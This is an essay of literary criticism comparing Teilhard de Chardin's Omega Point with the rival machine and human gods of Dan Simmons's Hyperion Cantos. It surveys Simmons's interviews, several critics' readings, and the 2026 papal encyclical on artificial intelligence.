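| | Is it already real? | Love or use? | Do individuals survive? | How many convergences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard's Omega | Yes, outside the evolution it draws on | Love | Yes, each still conscious of itself | One, though some may refuse it |
| The machine UI | No, the Core is still building it | Use | No | One, which tolerates no rival |
| The human UI | Not yet, but it can act on the past | Love in part, through Empathy | The novels don't say | One for humanity, at war with the machines' |
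| Aenea's teaching | The Void is real, but there is no end point | Love, freely chosen | The living stay separate, and the dead remain as memories | None |

The human UI is hard to place on the first question, because it lies far in the pilgrims' future, yet part of it may already be among them. This is the closest Simmons comes to Teilhard's Omega, which draws evolution toward itself. Simmons achieves this through time travel, whereas Teilhard needed a God outside time. Teilhard's Omega is therefore safe whatever happens on Earth, but the human UI could lose its war, and Johnny's two predicted futures suggest that it might never exist.

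Simmons follows Teilhard closely on the difference between loving people and using them. Teilhard complained that mass movements turn people into parts of a machine. In the Cantos, the farcasters and then the cruciform literally do this, while the people involved believe they benefit. Only the Void joins people through what they feel for one another. It resembles Teilhard's noosphere more than his Omega, because it has no one at its centre.

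The machine UI is no kinder to its makers than to humans. In Krekeler's summary, Ummon expects the finished god to feed on his data and energy until nothing of him remains. Ummon does the same to Johnny on a smaller scale when he crushes and absorbs him.

The Void is harder to judge. It preserves what the dead thought and felt, which is more than survives in the books and inventions that Teilhard considered a poor substitute for a person. But a memory that other people can hear isn't a person who goes on living, and I suspect no argument about quantum physics would have persuaded Teilhard that it is.

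Raul goes further and decides that he could not love Aenea as he does if he were immortal, because only people who live briefly and expect to lose each other can love that much. Teilhard believed almost the reverse, which is partly why his Omega had to be permanent.

Simmons departs furthest from Teilhard on convergence. Teilhard's case for Omega depends on the branches of life meeting at one point. Already in the first two novels, two lines of minds lead to two gods, who fight. Aenea abandons convergence and wants the branches to keep spreading. The series comes closest to Teilhard's final union at her death, when people on many worlds share her mind through the Void while remaining themselves. This sharing is brief, though, and afterwards those who have learned to take the first step can leave for any world they like.

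## What Simmons and his critics have said

Simmons seems to have said very little in public about Teilhard. His one substantial comment came in September 2001, when White suggested in *A Conversation With Dan Simmons* that the novels are hard on the Catholic Church. Simmons defended himself, then said the priest in the Priest's Tale was "based a bit on Teilhard de Chardin" and complained that readers and reviewers tend to ignore the connection. He said Teilhard foresaw a planet melded into a noosphere and "tied together by electronics", and that Aenea preaches precisely that.

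Simmons was right about the debt to Teilhard, though "precisely" is too strong. The description is odd because Aenea probably shares the fourth novel's view of Teilhard as a sentimentalist. Her Void also doesn't depend on electronics, and the great electronic network of the Cantos belongs to the Core. But Simmons said "noosphere", not "Omega Point", and Aenea roughly believes that human minds are growing into a shared layer, without believing that the layer is on its way to God.

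Where the interview and the last novel disagree, the novel is probably the better guide. In *Hyperion Revealed* (Locus Online, 1997), Simmons admitted that he had already changed the first book's meaning in the second, and said that *The Rise of Endymion* would give "a clear perspective" on the other three.

Simmons said a little more about AI. In BookPage's interview *World-class maker of worlds* (1997), Michael Alec Rose, a music professor, suggested to him that three powers compete for humanity in the series: the Church, artificial intelligence and people's freedom to choose their own fate. Simmons liked that summary. He added that artificial life interested him more than artificial intelligence, and described a new life form that arises in our data networks and comes "into living relation with humanity". He connected this with Keats's theme of one race of gods giving way to another. When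 Rose asked whether the books were a kind of prophecy, Simmons said he didn't believe in prophecy.

Neither Teilhard nor the Core comes up in Simmons's 2003 interview with Steven Silver or in a later Nightmare Magazine interview about his mountaineering novel *The Abominable*. In the second interview he talks about the Shrike, which he invented in the early 1970s for a story he told his pupils after lunch. He thought a monster was more frightening the less people knew about it. The Shrike is therefore much older than the plot about rival gods, and Simmons had a reason to leave its origins unclear. That may be why no theory about who sent it fits all four books.

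*Dan Simmons (via avatar) on the 'Hyperion Cantos'* (2025) consists of ChatGPT's words, not Simmons's. A blogger told the chatbot to adopt Simmons's persona and asked it about Aenea, the Pax and Zen. Its answers never mention Teilhard. They describe the Pax as "a grotesque caricature of the medieval Church", whereas Simmons told White that the Pax was a future Church and that he wasn't attacking the present one.

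### Is the series anti-Christian?

The critic John Clute, who wrote the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Simmons, would not have accepted that denial. He finds in the Endymion novels an antipathy to organised Christianity "as unrelenting and argued as Philip Pullman's". Pullman's trilogy *His Dark Materials*, from the same years, has a murderous Church and a God who turns out to be a feeble impostor.

Simmons told BookPage that he was "not anti-church by any means". He said his subject was what happens whenever religion joins with power, because controlling others almost always corrupts people. He told White that he had no axe to grind and that his own beliefs, "or lack of them", had no bearing on the books. He also said he loved organised religions and pointed out that the novels are full of them. They include the cult that worships the Shrike, the Templars, who revere the naturalist John Muir,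 and eventually Aenea's movement.

Simmons's own account fits the four books better than Clute's does, though he understates the anger in the last two. The crimes of the Pax give Clute plenty of evidence, but two of the most admirable people in the series, Duré and de Soya, are priests, and Pullman offers nothing comparable. Duré also objects to the cruciform on Christian grounds, and Simmons treats the dwindling Church of the first two novels rather gently.

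Clute also makes a less familiar argument about Aenea. He reads the series as a string of "godgames", plots in which hidden players manipulate everyone else, and he thinks Aenea is behind the last and largest of them. On his reading, she arranges her own martyrdom, and the pilgrims of the first two books were unwitting pieces in her game. If so, her advice to "choose again" sounds hollow. She knows a good deal of the future and keeps much of it from Raul, who loves her and resents the secrecy. She doesn't force anyone to drink her blood, whereas the Core uses people's brains without asking. That difference is real, but people whose choices depend on what a prophet decides to tell them are less free than Aenea claims.

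### What the critics make of the machines

Palmer, writing in 1999, compares the Cantos with the novels of Iain M. Banks, whose Culture is a rich and tolerant civilisation in which machines do all the work. He first contrasts the Core's appearance with that of cyberspace in the novels of William Gibson, who popularised the word. Gibson's data looks like a city at night, and a city is something people have built. When Lamia's mind enters the Core (*The Fall of Hyperion*, chapter 33), she has to stop thinking of it as a city and start thinking of it as an organic environment. Palmer concludes that technology in these books has become "another Nature", a wilderness that people happen to have started. He wrote mainly about the first two novels, but the Tierra story in the fourth and Simmons's remark about artificial life both support his conclusion.

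Palmer's second point is that hardly anyone in the Hegemony seems to work. He describes its citizens as living off technology "as the rich live off their parents' money", and he takes the houses with rooms on several planets as a caricature of people who drift between Manhattan, Aspen and Cannes. He calls the Core's secret use of the citizens' brains a return of repressed labour, after Freud's idea that what the mind represses returns in another form. This explains well why the twist feels like a judgement on the Hegemony as well as a surprise.

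Palmer is less convincing when he says that people in this kind of fiction can have adventures but cannot make political choices. His plot summary leaves out the largest political choice in the series, Gladstone's order to destroy the portals, which she gives knowing that it will end her state and probably her life. Palmer writes instead that the portals broke down because the Core had turned on its human masters.

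Marszalski asks what people owe to beings unlike themselves. He argues that moral codes have usually rested on sameness, so people recognise duties to those who share their customs, or at least their species, and feel free to mistreat everyone else. He thinks such codes will fail once humans have altered themselves and built new minds, and he finds examples of this failure throughout the Cantos. The Consul says that the Ousters no longer seem to follow "human logic". The Hegemony has outlawed androids, and one cybrid blames the distrust of his kind on a "Frankenstein monster syndrome", a fear of anything that looks human but isn't quite. Marszalski takes his remedy from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person has a claim on me before I know whether we have anything in common. Marszalski thinks Aenea teaches an ethics of this kind.

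However, Aenea argues from sameness. In the passage Marszalski relies on, she defends the Ousters and the AIs on the grounds that both came from "common Earth-human origins". She is asking people to count more beings as family, which is generous but isn't Levinas's argument. Her communion also depends on sameness, because it gives everyone who accepts it the same new sense. A follower of Levinas would ask what she owes to a mind with no human ancestry and no access to the Void, and Simmons says little about that in the novels.

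Marszalski's reading also suits some of the outsiders better than others. Ousters, androids and cybrids suffer because people think of them as alien. The Core's AIs don't, because they are powerful and independent, and they treat humans as equipment. Marszalski concedes that their motives lie beyond anything he would call ethics, but still wants to include them. He admires Sol Weintraub for trusting his baby to the Shrike, the most alien creature in the books. Sol gets his daughter back, but the Shrike has also hung Martin Silenus on a tree of thorns, so it would be a mistake to generalise from Sol's luck.

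Marszalski uses "transhuman" for people enhanced by technology, and calls the Hegemony's citizens a light version and the Ousters a hard version. Otero i Besolí (2024) has written on the limits of the terms "transhuman" and "posthuman". Neither fits the Cantos easily, because both suggest a progression away from ordinary humanity, usually toward immortality. In the last two novels, the immortals are the conservatives, who regard themselves as the true humans and the Ousters as monsters. Aenea's followers have altered blood and can walk between planets, but they have become mortal again.

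Ahonen compares the AIs of *Hyperion* with the history of AI in science fiction and with real AI. The thesis is dated November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the comparison has become more interesting since. The Core's descent from Tierra's parasites doesn't much resemble the history of today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. Johnny is a closer match, since he also derives from human writing, and he is never sure how far he is Keats and how far a very good copy.

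### Who notices Teilhard

Simmons had a point when he complained that reviewers overlook Teilhard. Palmer, Marszalski and Clute don't mention him. Marszalski's omission is a pity, because Teilhard's belief that union differentiates would have been a useful alternative to Levinas.

The SF Encyclopedia, which carries Clute's entry, also has one on Teilhard's central idea. *Omega Point*, last updated in 2018, covers more than a dozen writers, starting with Olaf Stapledon and his cosmic mind in *Star Maker* (1937) and including Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. It even includes a trilogy by George Zebrowski that it describes as using the concept "rather more loosely". It doesn't mention Simmons, although he made Teilhard a saint and named a pope after him. The omission may be defensible, because most of the stories listed show some version of the Omega Point coming about or under way, while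 Simmons's characters argue about it and the last novel rejects it. Still, a reader who wants to know what science fiction has done with Teilhard would expect to find Simmons there.

The conference paper *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos*, presented to the American Academy of Religion in November 2025 in a session on transhuman mysticism, discusses Teilhard. Its abstract presents the novels' universal force of empathy as a reply to people who now claim that "empathy is a sin", and connects the novels' concern for living things with current disputes over the environment. Simmons would probably have welcomed the environmental connection, since he told Locus in 1997 that ecology struck him as an almost sacred force.

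The paper's main claim about AI is that the Cantos look forward to humans and AIs converging. But Simmons's own phrase was "living relation", which requires two separate parties. Ecology supports the same reading, because an ecologist values a forest for the number of different things living in it. That is much closer to Aenea's hope that life will diversify than to any merger. The paper is right about where Simmons got his idea of an unfinished humanity, but he didn't adopt Teilhard's ending.

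### Magnifica Humanitas

Simmons died on 21 February 2026. Some of the rereading that followed was personal, such as Literary Hub's *On the Road to Canterbury*, by a novelist who had known him slightly in Colorado. The books became topical for a different reason after 25 May, when the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) in which Pope Leo XIV writes about protecting the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. A meme soon circulated that showed Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the Vatican beside the cover of a Hyperion book.

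In *AIPolitics 17.5*, a newsletter piece from the same days, Saunders tries to explain why the novels kept coming up. He claims that the encyclical's way of thinking about AI is recognisably Teilhard's, and that Simmons anticipated this in 1989 when he imagined a Catholic Church that would judge AI by Teilhard's ideas and treat it as a continuation of human consciousness rather than a rival.

The first claim rests mostly on vocabulary. According to Saunders, the encyclical describes AI as "cultivated, not built", calls what goes on inside the models "unknown", and presents the technology as an extension of human work. Almost any machine-learning engineer would say the first two, because engineers set up a training process and can't simply read off what it has produced. Saunders suggests that Anthropic's researchers also sound Teilhardian when they talk this way, because they treat a model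 as having an interior worth interpreting. But Teilhard's "within" was consciousness, which instruments can't reach, while these researchers study a very large set of numbers that they can measure. The third idea does appear in Teilhard's essay on the noosphere, though Christians were writing about the dignity of work long before him.

Saunders quotes no passage in which Leo cites Teilhard. He thinks it a safe bet that Leo has read Teilhard because the pope trained as a mathematician, but that is a weak reason. He also notes that Benedict XVI spoke well of Teilhard in a homily at Aosta in 2009. That shows a pope can do so without scandal, but it isn't evidence about this encyclical. The case would be stronger if the encyclical contained some of the beliefs that set Teilhard apart, such as the convergence of minds or an Omega that already exists, but Saunders finds neither there.

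The pope has been fairly open about a different influence, Leo XIII. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed the text on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, that letter was the main reason he chose the name Leo. He has said that the Church now faces "another industrial revolution", and that AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. This is the language of Catholic social teaching, which deals with what employers, workers and governments owe one another. Leo XIV may also admire Teilhard, but Saunders hasn't shown that he does.

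Saunders's second claim is weaker because it gets the plot wrong. He says that the Church in the novels treats the Core's ambitions as a matter for theological judgement, and that Pope Julius VI sees the cruciform as a question of human dignity. Julius has in fact made a secret pact with the Core that harms his own flock. The Church's history in the novels doesn't support the claim either. In the 1989 novel the Church seemed likely to disappear, and the mighty Church of the 1996 novel recovered because of the AIs. The Cantos is therefore a poor example for Saunders's larger argument, which is that the Catholic Church outlasts every technology and so gets to judge it. His other example, Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), is much better. In that novel, monks preserve scientific knowledge through a dark age, and the Church is still there to ask what people mean to do with it.

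Saunders is partly right that the novels treat AI as continuous with humanity, but they also treat the Core as humanity's rival. Aenea counts the AIs as kin, but she says so only in the last novel. In the first two, the Core's god is at war with humanity's. Kirkus Reviews calls the Core "hostile".

He never mentions Duré, the one Teilhardian pope in the series, who would have helped his argument most. The blog post *260728* (2026), whose writer wants to compile an anthology of Teilhard's modern heirs, may be referring to Duré when it calls the Catholic Church of the Cantos "neo-Teilhardian", but the description fits the Church only while he is pope. The meme is arguably closer to the story than either essay. It puts a picture of an AI company's co-founder at the Vatican next to that cover, which will remind anyone who has finished the series of the bargain between the Church and the Core.
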